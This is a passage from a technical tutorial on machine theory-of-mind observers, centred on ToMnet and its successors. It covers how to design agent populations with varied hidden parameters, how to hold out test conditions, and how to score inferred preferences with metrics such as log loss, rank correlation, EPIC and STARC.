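where α is the concentration. Before any observation the answer is 0.2 for every species. After a single move to the left, it rises to 0.96 with α at 0.01 but only to 0.25 with α at 3. After five moves out of five to the left, it is 0.99 for the first species and 0.40 for the second.

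ToMnet's predictions came close to these ideal values, although Rabinowitz and colleagues had not given the network the formula or α. A network trained on one species made worse predictions about another, which is consistent with it having learned the typical behavior of the species it was trained on. When the researchers trained one network on a mixture of near-deterministic and highly random agents, it learned that an agent could be either kind and adjusted its predictions to the agent it was observing.

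They did not find this surprising, since earlier work had shown that networks trained this way approximate Bayesian inference. But this is their only experiment that compares the network with a known best answer. The others don't show how much better the network's predictions could have been.

### Goals from a walk or a few snapshots

The next agents planned their routes to objects. ToMnet saw one complete walk by an agent on one board, then the starting position on another board. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that its predictions for the next move, the object eaten and the squares visited qualitatively matched what the agents did. Their evidence is mainly individual examples, so it is hard to tell how often the network was wrong.

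In a harder version, the network received only snapshots, between zero and ten of them, each showing one position and one move from a past board. A single move can be ambiguous, because a step to the right may bring the agent closer to two or three objects. But the objects lie in different places on each board, so several snapshots together can single out one colour. The average probability the network gave to the agent's true move rose with the number of snapshots.

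Even with no snapshots, the network did better than chance. It had learned behaviors shared by agents across the population, such as leaving corners and eating the only object within reach. In one example, the snapshots suggested that the agent preferred pink, and the network predicted that it would head for pink from most of the board. But from a walled-off chamber in the top right corner, the network predicted that the agent would eat the blue object, the quickest way to end the episode. A fixed rule such as "this agent goes to pink" would fail there.

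Rabinowitz and colleagues then plotted the character embeddings of 100 agents, which in this experiment had only two numbers each, and coloured each point by the agent's true favourite object. Agents with the same favourite were grouped together, and agents that the network had not yet observed were in the middle. The same grouping appeared when they trained a network to predict only the next action, without giving it a record of which objects agents had eaten. This is their best evidence that a network can extract a preference from behaviour without a label for it. But these agents differed mainly in their preferences, so there was little else for a two-number summary of each agent to capture.

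The third version is the opening trial, where a fifth of the agents lose 0.5 for every move. The network's predictions were more cautious after the short walk to green than after the long walk to orange.

A rough calculation shows why it should be. Suppose the nearest object is green and the agent eats it. An agent with the high move cost would nearly always do this. An ordinary agent would do it only if green happened to be its favourite, which has a probability of about one in four. Bayes' rule then gives

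$$P(\text{high cost} \mid \text{ate nearest}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5$$

So the agent is as likely to be keeping its path short as to have a strong preference for green. On a new board where green is far away, it is about equally likely to go to green or to the nearest object. In the published example, ToMnet mostly predicted nearby objects. However, the figure shows only the most probable object for each starting square, not how much more probable it was than the others.

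### Agents that learned their own behaviour

The agents so far followed simple rules that an experimenter could have written into a Bayesian observer. Rabinowitz and colleagues next used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks as target agents. Nobody designed these agents' behaviour, and some of it was far from optimal.

The task also became longer. A fifth object, the subgoal, gave a reward of 1 without ending the episode. Eating any of the other four objects ended the episode, and only the agent's preferred object gave another reward of 1. An agent therefore did best by visiting the subgoal first and then its preferred object. Boards had up to six walls, and each move reduced the reward by 0.005.

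The agents came from three species. Blind agents had a memory but could not see the board, only their own last action and reward. Memoryless agents saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves and reacted to what was in it. The third species had both the window and a memory. The observer still saw the whole board but was not given the agent's species.

ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others. The test agents came from the same three species and had the same four possible favourites, so they were new individuals but not new kinds of agent. The experimenters made agents with different favourites by swapping the colours in a trained network's input, so that an agent that had preferred blue now preferred pink. Each set of 120 therefore contains only 30 separately trained networks.

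After observing past episodes, ToMnet predicted different behavior for each species: blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, memoryless agents would eat whatever they came across, and agents with both sight and memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

To find out which parts of the network mattered, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions without the character net, without the mental state net, and without either. They also shuffled the embeddings in trained networks, so that the prediction net received another agent's embedding. The table gives the losses on test agents, where lower is better.

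| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object eaten | Future squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

An action loss of 1.12 means the network typically gave the agent's true move a probability of 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 means a probability of 0.48. So even the network with neither net, which received only the current board, did much better than a blind guess, which would give 0.20, because it had learned what agents in general do in such a position. The rest of the improvement came from information about the individual agent.

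Nearly all of the gain in predicting the object comes from the character net, because an agent's favourite stays the same across episodes and its past episodes show which object that is. For predicting the next action, the other net helps too, because the current episode can show, for instance, whether the agent has already visited the subgoal.

Shuffling the character embeddings raised the object loss to 0.78, more than double the loss of a network with no information about the agent. The prediction net evidently relies heavily on the embedding and makes confident mistakes when given the wrong one. The experiment does not show what the embedding contains, because the wrong embedding could give the prediction net the wrong species, the wrong favourite object, or both.

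The full network did about as well on test agents as on training agents, with action losses of 0.73 and 0.72. With only the mental state net, the loss rose from 0.83 on training agents to 0.98 on test agents.

### The information bottleneck

With these more complicated agents, the character embedding was no longer easy to read. An embedding of two numbers was too small for good predictions. The network predicted well with eight, but Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no pattern in them. Nothing in the training had pushed the network to store separate facts about an agent in separate parts of the embedding.

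They solved this with a variational information bottleneck, a method that charges the network for the information it stores. Instead of eight fixed numbers, the character net now outputs eight bell curves, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The prediction net receives a random draw from each curve. The training loss gains a term that measures how far each curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

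$$\beta \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

This β weights the penalty on information and is unrelated to the β for an agent's reliability. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised it gradually from 0 to 0.01 during training. A curve with the standard shape has no penalty, but it is the same for every agent and so carries no information. To record something about an agent, the network has to shift the mean or narrow the curve. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the bracket and its factor of one half come to 2.3, so the penalty is 0.023 when β is 0.01. The total loss still falls if the network records a fact that reduces the prediction loss by more than that, such as the agent's favourite object.

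The network used four of the eight numbers and left the others at the standard shape. Two of the four separated the three species, and the other two separated the four favourites. For blind agents, the numbers for the favourite also stayed at the standard shape, because a blind agent cannot steer towards the object it prefers and its favourite therefore can't be inferred from its behaviour.

The memoryless agents also formed two clusters in the embedding, reflecting a difference the experimenters had not known about. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the predictions for the two clusters and found that one group followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. These are the left-hand and right-hand rules for getting through a maze, and each agent had settled on one during training.

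The method makes an embedding easier to interpret, but someone still has to work out what it represents. The experimenters could see that two of the numbers stood for the favourite object because they knew each agent's true favourite and coloured the points by it. For the wall-followers, they had to compare predicted moves square by square. When nobody knows a target's hidden parameters, researchers can only compare predicted moves.

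### The swap test for false beliefs

In the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, a child watches Sally put an object in one place and leave. Anne moves the object while Sally is away, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who names the new location has failed to separate what Sally knows from what the child knows.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly trade places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could see at most two squares in each direction, so a swap outside that range did not change its next step. ToMnet's input included the whole board and every swap.

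In the staged version, the agent passed its favourite blue object, then walked away to reach the subgoal. The experimenters varied the length of this walk so that the swap happened either inside or outside the agent's window. They measured the proportion by which a swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back towards where it had seen blue. For the real agents, this probability dropped sharply when the swap was within two squares and did not change when it was farther away. ToMnet, which had seen four past episodes of each agent, predicted the same pattern.

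ToMnet might happen to do well on a staged scenario, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also used ordinary test boards on which the agent had seen its favourite on the way to the subgoal. On each board, they compared the agent's behaviour with and without a swap, then did the same for ToMnet's predictions. The network correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect the agent's next step more than distant ones. But the predicted effect did not drop sharply at the edge of the agent's window, and the network overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It also predicted that an agent that had missed a swap would correct its course later. When the population included agents with different windows, the network inferred from past behaviour how far each could see and adjusted its predictions.

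The trained agents did not always react sensibly, even to changes they could see. In one example, a swap put an agent's favourite object directly above it, but the agent became only slightly more likely to step up, and usually went back for the object a little later. An observer that assumed optimal planning would mispredict the first step, whereas a network trained on such agents can learn to predict the delay.

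Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that a network trained only on boards where objects never moved showed the same pattern in its predictions about swaps. It had never seen a swap, so it cannot have memorised how agents respond to one, but it may not have needed any notion of belief. On boards without swaps, a network can already learn that an agent's next step depends on the squares around it and on what it passed earlier, and this alone would produce the right prediction when something changes out of sight. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe an "implicit understanding" and credit the agents' behaviour more than any special feature of their network. A critical paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes the success of ToMnet-N, a successor to their network, mostly to patterns in its training data.

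In the last experiment, the observer did train on a hidden state. Rabinowitz and colleagues had the agents report, at every step, how likely they thought each object was to be on each of the 121 squares or missing from the board. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with smaller windows would hold false beliefs more often. Its character embedding clearly separated blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 window from the rest, but barely distinguished a 7-by-7 window from a 9-by-9 one, because agents with those two windows behave similarly. The reports were a side output of each agent's network and did not influence its moves, so a correct prediction shows what the agent would report, which may differ from what guides its behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues concede that such labels are harder to get outside a simulation.

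### Observers since 2018

Some later observers store an agent's past differently. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses past episodes to generate some of the prediction net's weights, so each agent in effect gets its own predictor. In one mixed population, this network identified the current intention of agents that search by guesswork 82% of the time, against 76% for ToMnet. The same group later argued that a single embedding loses details from long ago. Their *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) stores individual moments from past episodes and retrieves those that resemble the present. It observes only the room that the agent is in, a restriction ToMnet did not have.

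More importantly for testing, many of these networks now train on the hidden parameters themselves. Both networks just described use the agent's true preference and intention as labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses intention labels from Overcooked, a game where players cook together. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the network predict a simulated pedestrian's destination using only the path so far and its estimates of what the pedestrian wants and believes. An experimenter can then edit an estimate, for instance by marking a café as closed, and see how the prediction changes. The answers of a network trained on hidden parameters can be scored directly, but its success no longer shows that learning to predict behaviour is enough to make a network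 infer what an agent wants.

Other work uses bigger maps or replaces embeddings with programs. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) predict destinations on a campus map with 3,185 locations. They report far smaller errors than ToMnet's but acknowledge that nothing ties their network's internal variables to actual mental states. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write short programs that could explain an agent's moves, then use Bayes' rule to weigh them against what the agent did. In a grid world, this predicted actions better than a neural network modelled on ToMnet. A person can read the programs, but the method predicts only the agent's actions, not its goals or beliefs.

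## Vary the hidden parameters and hold some back

Before training an observer, the experimenter chooses a range for each hidden parameter of the target agents. The range determines how much the observer has to infer. If all the agents had the same move cost, for example, the observer could learn that cost during training and would not have to estimate it from each agent's walks. The experimenter also decides which agents, boards and parameter values to keep out of training, and a good test score means little unless readers know which ones were held out.

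### Object rewards

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's four rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.01. One measure of how lopsided such rewards are is the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single object has the whole reward and 0.25 if all four are worth the same. With a concentration of *a*, the expected square of any one reward is

$$E[r_i^2] = \frac{a(a+1)}{4a(4a+1)}$$

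and adding up four of these gives

$$E\Big[\sum_i r_i^2\Big] = \frac{a+1}{4a+1}$$

This is 0.97 with *a* at 0.01, 0.79 with *a* at 0.1, and 0.40 with *a* at 1.

At 0.01, the observer only has to identify the agent's favourite of four colours, which takes two bits of information. At 1, every way of dividing the total reward among the objects is equally likely. The favourite's reward then averages 0.52, and the others average 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Identifying the correct ranking out of 24 takes 4.6 bits, and the observer also has to infer the gaps between the rewards.

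The move cost determines whether those gaps affect behaviour. Suppose an agent's second choice is five steps nearer than its favourite. With a cost of 0.01 per step, the agent settles for its second choice if the gap between the two rewards is below 0.05. With a cost of 0.05, it settles if the gap is below 0.25. The table gives the approximate share of agents that would settle.

| Concentration | Step cost 0.01 | Step cost 0.05 |
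|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 58% |

To test whether an observer learns trade-offs, the experimenter needs fairly similar rewards and a penalty per move large enough that agents give up their favourite on some boards.

The experimenter should also make every object equally likely to be the favourite. Otherwise, an observer could beat chance without watching the agent. A Dirichlet distribution with the same concentration for every object meets this requirement. *MindZero* (2026) similarly assumes a uniform prior in a task where the observer infers which two coloured blocks a person on a grid wants to bring together.

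### Move cost, sight, memory and noise

Movement penalties are most informative at intermediate values, where an agent accepts some detours and refuses others. Without a penalty, an agent has no reason to take the short way, so a detour is not evidence of a strong preference. If the penalty is too high, the agent's behaviour no longer reveals its preferences. At 0.5 per step, the high penalty in the opening trial, even an object worth nearly 1 justifies only one extra step.

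The effect of an agent's field of view depends on the size of the board. From the centre of an 11-by-11 board, a 3-by-3 window covers 7% of the squares, a 7-by-7 window 40% and a 9-by-9 window 67%. An agent with a narrow window often walks past its favourite object without seeing it, so its preference takes longer to infer. Two wide windows are hard to tell apart, as Rabinowitz and colleagues found with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 windows.

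A wide window can hide other parameters too. Nguyen and colleagues built agents that have to find a key and a door in their preferred colour. Some search by walking at random, while others guess where the object is, go there, and guess again if they were wrong. With a 9-by-9 window, the two kinds of agent behaved similarly, presumably because they rarely had to search for long. A test of whether an observer can infer the search strategy therefore has to include narrower windows.

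Memory affects behaviour only if something the agent saw earlier matters later. If the agent can see the whole board and the episode ends when it reaches the first object, it would act the same with or without memory. In the subgoal task, memory can affect behaviour because the agent may pass its favourite object on the way to the subgoal and have to find it again.

Noise makes each walk less informative, so the observer needs more walks. Most experimenters add noise as random slips, but they can also limit how well an agent plans. Each agent in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) can use only a set number of samples to plan, and agents with fewer samples make poorer choices.

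For beliefs, the experimenter has to choose how often agents are wrong. Doering and colleagues simulated pedestrians on a campus with 24 destinations, some of which a pedestrian might wrongly believe to be closed. The observer had to predict which ones. Its predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of "closed" predictions that were right with the share of "closed" beliefs that were found. F1 was 0.39 in the main population, where about 13.5% of beliefs were "closed", and 0.52 in a second population, where about 30% were. Doering and colleagues attribute the low first score largely to the scarcity of "closed" examples.

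However, F1 also rises when "closed" is the correct answer more often. Answering "closed" for every destination would score 0.24 in the first population and 0.46 in the second. The observer's lead over that baseline shrank from 0.15 to 0.06, so its higher F1 is weak evidence that it got better at inferring beliefs.

### Why the parameters must be crossed

Suppose a program generates boards on which an agent's favourite object is always the nearest one. An agent that loves orange and an agent that hates walking will both go to orange every time, so an observer can't tell them apart however many walks it sees. If the favourite is nearest on nine boards out of ten, only one board in ten is informative, and an observer that sees three walks has a 73% chance of seeing none on an informative board. An observer can score well on such boards by always predicting that the agent will go to the nearest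 object.

The remedy is a crossed design, which includes every combination of parameter values. A small one could combine four favourite colours, two step costs (0.01 and 0.1) and two levels of reliability (β = 2 and β = 10), giving 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of agent. The table shows the probability that an agent goes to its favourite, depending on how far away the favourite is compared with the nearest other object. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes that the favourite is worth 1 and the other objects 0, and that each walk is a single Boltzmann choice between those two objects.

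| Step cost and β | 4 steps nearer | 4 steps farther | 15 steps farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, β = 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.1, β = 2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.01, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When the favourite is nearer, all the agents usually go to it, and the observer can learn little about cost or reliability from their walks. The two kinds of reliable agent are still indistinguishable when the favourite is four steps farther away, but they can be told apart completely at fifteen steps. The experimenter therefore has to pair each board layout with each setting of the agents' parameters, or the observer cannot learn some of the parameters.

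The same design can test whether the observer handles new combinations. The experimenter leaves four of the 16 kinds out of training, one for each colour:

- orange-lovers with a low cost and low reliability;
- green-lovers with a high cost and low reliability;
- blue-lovers with a low cost and high reliability;
- pink-lovers with a high cost and high reliability.

Training still includes every colour with both costs and with both levels of reliability. With ten agents of each remaining kind, there are 120 training agents. Five new agents of each of the 16 kinds make 80 test agents, 20 of which have a combination absent from training. If each agent walks on ten boards of each layout, the experiment produces 6,000 walks. Each agent's exact cost and β are drawn from a narrow band around the chosen values, so no two agents are identical. A neural observer would need many more walks, but the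 proportions can stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues crossed four colour preferences, two search strategies and four window sizes to get 32 kinds of agent. Their mixed training included all 32, so the accuracy they report for that training does not show how well the observer would do on a new combination.

### Boards that set preference against distance

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) deliberately varied the conflict between preference and distance. They measured a board's complexity as the agent's distance to its favourite object minus its distance to the nearest other object. This difference is at most 1 on simple boards and at least 4 on complex boards. They left it uncontrolled on a third set of boards, which they called random. They otherwise used the same rewards and penalties as Rabinowitz and colleagues, including the concentration of 0.01.

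Their observer is neither a neural network nor an inverted planner. It follows instance-based learning theory, a psychological account of how people decide from experience. Each memory, or instance, records a situation, an action and the outcome. Its activation, which determines how easily the observer can retrieve it, is

$$A = \ln \sum_{t'} (t - t')^{-d} + \text{noise}$$

where *t* is the present, *t′* runs over the earlier times at which the instance occurred, and *d* is the rate of forgetting. Nguyen and Gonzalez set *d* to 0.5, the usual value, without fitting it to data. Leaving out the noise, an instance that occurred 1 and 4 steps ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or 0.41, and one that occurred only once, 16 steps ago, has an activation of −1.39. To value an action, the observer averages the outcomes it remembers, giving more weight to memories that are easier to retrieve. Nguyen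 and Gonzalez, in *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, had introduced the observer a year earlier.

The target agents learned by trial and error, with 500 practice episodes on each board. The observer also had 500 episodes to learn from the agent's behaviour on one board, and then predicted the first step the agent would take and the object it would eat on a new board. The table gives the observer's accuracy for 100 agents at each level of complexity, with 95% margins of error of 0.08 to 0.09. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

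| Boards | First step | Object eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Complex | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The target agents made more mistakes on complex boards, where they often ended up at a nearer object they did not want, even though an agent that had learned the board perfectly would, with these rewards and costs, still walk twenty steps to its favourite. The observer learns what an agent likes from what it eats, so these mistakes led it to wrong inferences. The experiment cannot separate this effect from any added difficulty in inferring preferences when the favourite is far away. Using target agents that plan perfectly would keep their behaviour consistent while the boards vary.

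When the observer received only single moves from past boards, its accuracy was considerably lower, and the level of complexity made almost no difference. In this condition, it predicted that the agent's favourite was in the part of the board the agent had visited most.

Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the task to 198 people online. Each participant watched 20 episodes on random boards. In each, they saw the first half of the agent's path, predicted its next step and the object it would eat, and then saw the rest. Afterwards they made the same two predictions for six new boards (two simple, two complex and two random). They predicted the object less accurately on complex boards than on simple or random ones. Their accuracy in predicting the agent's first step differed significantly only between simple and complex boards.

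The comparison found no significant difference between people and the observer at any level. Nguyen and Gonzalez take this as evidence that the two are well aligned, but the observer's accuracy has margins of about 0.09, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. To show that two accuracies are equal, an experimenter has to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible and then rule out anything larger. People had also watched 20 episodes instead of 500, so similar accuracy does not imply that people and the observer learn in the same way.

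The participants also answered questionnaires about false beliefs, perspective-taking and nested thoughts such as "X believes that Y thinks". Their scores did not correlate significantly with their accuracy in the grid world. The task may require a different ability, but four questions per questionnaire and six test boards are probably too few to detect a modest correlation.

Doering and colleagues created a similar conflict on their campus by selecting walks where a pedestrian heading for one of its five favourite places passed within 50 metres of one of its five least favourite. They checked which of the two places the observer rated as the more likely goal when the pedestrian was closest to the least favourite one. Overall, their observer picked the true goal more often than two networks trained without labels for preferences and beliefs, but no network was best for every pattern of beliefs.

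### Grades of held-out test

A held-out test can differ from training in several ways. The table orders them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| New in the test | What training included | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | The same agent on other maps | Nguyen and Gonzalez's new boards |
| Agents of the same kind | Other agents with the same parameter values | ToMnet's 120 test agents |
| Combinations | Each value, but not this combination | The four omitted kinds in the design above |
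| Values outside the range | Only higher or only lower values | Weaker planners than any in training |
| Kinds of agent | Agents that see, remember or search differently | A search strategy the observer has not met |
| Rules of the world | The same agents under other rules | Objects that swap places for the first time |

ToMnet's 120 test agents differed from its training agents only in their random seeds. A seed fixes the chance events in a network's training, such as its starting weights, so agents with different seeds can learn to behave differently. The results show that ToMnet did more than memorise individual agents. But its training data included all twelve combinations of species and preference, so the test does not show how it would handle a new combination or a fourth species.

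Doering and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test. They crossed new agents, whose preferences were drawn independently, with new patterns of false belief, using 15 agents and 480 episodes in each cell. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the observer, after seeing the whole path, ranked the correct destination first among the 24.

| | Belief patterns from training | New belief patterns |
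|---|---|---|
| Training agents | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| New agents | 56.9 | 55.9 |

Accuracy did not fall with new agents. It may have fallen slightly with new beliefs, but with 480 episodes, each figure has a sampling error of at least 2 percentage points, and more if episodes by the same agent are similar.

The two new belief patterns also test different things. In one, the agents believe that five places are closed. Agents in training had believed each of these places closed, but never all five together. The other pattern includes two places that no agent in training had believed closed, so the observer had never seen a false belief about them. The table pools the results for the two patterns, which could hide a failure on the second.

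A test on new values is also less demanding when the parameter has less effect on the prediction. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of their network that represents beliefs, its accuracy on the familiar belief patterns changed by less than one percentage point. An observer can evidently predict most destinations without inferring beliefs, so high accuracy on new beliefs is weak evidence that it inferred them.

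*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* trained an observer on agents that could use up to 250 samples in planning, then tested it on agents limited to 150, 50, 25 and 5. The observer still predicted the new agents' targets well, but its accuracy fell the more they differed from the training agents.

A mismatch in noise can be worse. The earlier calculation for random agents implies that an observer trained on near-deterministic agents will predict with near certainty that an agent repeats a single observed move, even if the agent is highly random. It is often sensible to train on both kinds, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did, but the experimenter then needs even more extreme values for the test.

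Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when an observer is trained on one kind of agent at a time. The "dynamic traits" in their title are the observer's description of an agent, which it recalculates as it sees more of the agent's past. The agent's preference, search strategy and window stay the same. In the sequential training, the observer spent 30,000 iterations on agents with one strategy and one window size, then moved to the next kind and never saw the earlier agents again. The first order began with the agents that search by guesswork, and the second with those that search at random. The table gives the observer's accuracy in predicting whether the guessing agents were currently trying to find an object, go to it or pick it up.

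| Training | ToMnet | Dynamic traits network |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| First order | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| Second order | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Both networks lost more than 20 percentage points when they were trained on the kinds one after another. The network that recalculates traits lost less in the second order, but the choice between mixed and sequential training mattered much more than the choice of network.

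These accuracies cover agents the observer had already met. To measure performance on kinds still to come, Nguyen and colleagues tested the observer after each stage on all the later kinds and averaged the results:

$$FWT = \frac{\sum_{j=2}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1} acc_{i,j}}{\tfrac{1}{2}M(M-1)}$$

Here *M* is the number of kinds in the sequence, and *acc<sub>i,j</sub>* is the accuracy on kind *j* after training on the first *i* kinds. The dynamic traits network scored higher than ToMnet. However, the average mixes easy and hard cases, because a later kind may differ from an earlier one only by a slightly wider window. Reporting each pair separately would show whether the observer generalizes to a search strategy it was not trained on.

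The grades are only roughly in order of difficulty. New rules are graded among the hardest changes, yet ToMnet handled swaps that were absent from its training, perhaps because a swap the agent can't see doesn't change its next step. A harder test would use a rule that changes what the agent should do. For example, if agents in training always stop after eating one object, the experimenter could let them eat two. The observer would then have to infer an agent's second choice and predict a route that accounts for both choices. An observer that inverts a planner can work out the new route if given the new rule, whereas a neural observer has to rely on what it learned under the old one.

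## Score the inference and rule out shortcuts

An observer can predict every choice an agent makes in a test and still be wrong about what the agent wants. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 from orange, 0.3 from green, 0.15 from blue and 0.05 from pink, and loses 0.01 per step. On an open 11-by-11 board, the agent loses at most 0.19 by taking a detour, which is less than the 0.2 gap between orange and green, so it always eats orange. The observer has seen boards where walls blocked orange and the agent chose green over pink, but the observer mixed up the two colours and inferred 0.05 for green and 0.3 for pink. If every test board is open, the observer still correctly predicts orange every time.

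The mistake matters when someone acts on the inference. Suppose a helper program uses the observer's numbers to choose which object to fetch for the agent on a board without orange. It brings pink, and the agent gets a reward of 0.05 when it could have had 0.3.

A score can therefore measure how well the observer predicts behaviour, how well it recovers the hidden parameter, or how good a new decision based on the inference is. Work on inverse reinforcement learning makes similar distinctions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the error in a reward function separately from how well the resulting policy imitates the expert. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates learning a reward for its own sake from learning it to produce an agent that performs well. An observer can also infer all four rewards correctly and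 still predict badly. If it assumes far too high a β, it will be overconfident about an agent that often slips.

### Predictions of behaviour

Accuracy is the share of trials in which the observer's most probable answer was right. Log loss also depends on how confident the observer was:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of trials, and *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the observer assigned in advance to the agent's action on trial *i*. Lower scores are better.

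For example, two observers each name the right object out of four on 80% of trials. One always gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.99, and both divide the rest equally among the other three objects. Their log losses are 0.72 and 1.15. Assigning 0.25 to every object would give a loss of 1.39, so overconfidence removes most of the second observer's advantage over guessing.

Calibration measures this fault directly. The experimenter groups predictions by their stated probability and checks how often each group came true. The overconfident observer's predictions of 0.99 came true only 80% of the time. Calibration is a poor measure by itself, because an observer that always gives 0.25 to each of four equally common favourites is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any agent. Log loss is better for comparing observers, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and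 the best prediction is an uncertain one.

### The favourite object and the ranking

When one object has nearly all the reward, as in the population that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, accuracy at predicting the preferred object measures most of what there is to infer. This accuracy is easy to understand but hard to compare between experiments. For example, Mao and colleagues report that ToMnet+, a later version of ToMnet, predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy. How impressive that is depends on the number of possible targets and how often agents chose the most common one.

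When the rewards are more even, a rank correlation tests whether the observer has the whole order right. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of objects and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between an object's true rank and its inferred rank. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1. The observer that confused green and pink put each of them two places from its true rank, so its correlation is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2, despite its perfect predictions.

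With four objects, a random guess has a one in six chance of scoring 0.8 or more, so the experimenter has to average over many agents. The measure also penalises swapping the top two objects the same as swapping the bottom two, although the first usually affects behaviour much more.

An experimenter can get a ranking from a neural observer too, even if it outputs only predictions. One way is to give each of the six pairs of objects its own board, with the two objects at equal distances from the agent and the other two walled off, and record which object the observer expects the agent to eat.

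### Distances between reward functions

If the observer outputs numbers, scoring it by the difference between those numbers and the true rewards can be badly misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a huge difference without changing any preference. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses every preference.

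Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such harmless differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and 𝔼 averages over them. The formula adds the average reward for leaving *s′*, then subtracts the average reward for leaving *s* and an overall average.

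In the earlier row of four squares, for example, with a potential of 0.30 on grey and no discounting, shaping adds 0.30 to the reward for stepping from plain to grey. If all four squares are equally likely, shaping also lowers the average reward for leaving grey by 0.225, raises the average for leaving plain by 0.075, and leaves the overall average unchanged. The formula therefore cancels the shaping, giving 0.30 − 0.225 − 0.075 = 0.

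EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized functions over a chosen set of moves and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Scale and added constants don't affect a correlation, so they don't affect the distance either. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the opening example, the correlation across just the four object rewards, which have no shaping to remove, is 0.46, and the distance is 0.52.

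Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with a 3-by-3 grid world. Two of its reward functions, Path and Cliff, lead an agent along the same route if every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff changes, because the agent accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. An experimenter who only watched agents that never slipped could conclude that the two functions were equivalent, even though the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

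STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also takes the rules of the world into account. One way to compute the standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where *V<sup>π</sup>* is the total reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows some fixed policy π, such as moving at random, and *S′* is where the action leads. The result is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would average from that state. STARC then divides each function by its overall size, which removes scale, and measures the distance between them.

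Suppose a step onto ice sends the agent left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives 0.2 for sliding left and nothing for sliding right, and another gives 0.1 either way. The agent cannot choose which way it slides, so the difference never affects its decisions. STARC ignores this difference, but EPIC generally does not. The table shows how each distance handles reward changes that don't affect an agent's preferences.

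| Change to the reward function | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Add the same constant to every reward | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Add potential-based shaping | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Move reward between chance outcomes of one action, keeping the average | Counts it | Ignores it |
| Change the reward for a move that the rules make impossible | Counts it | Ignores it |

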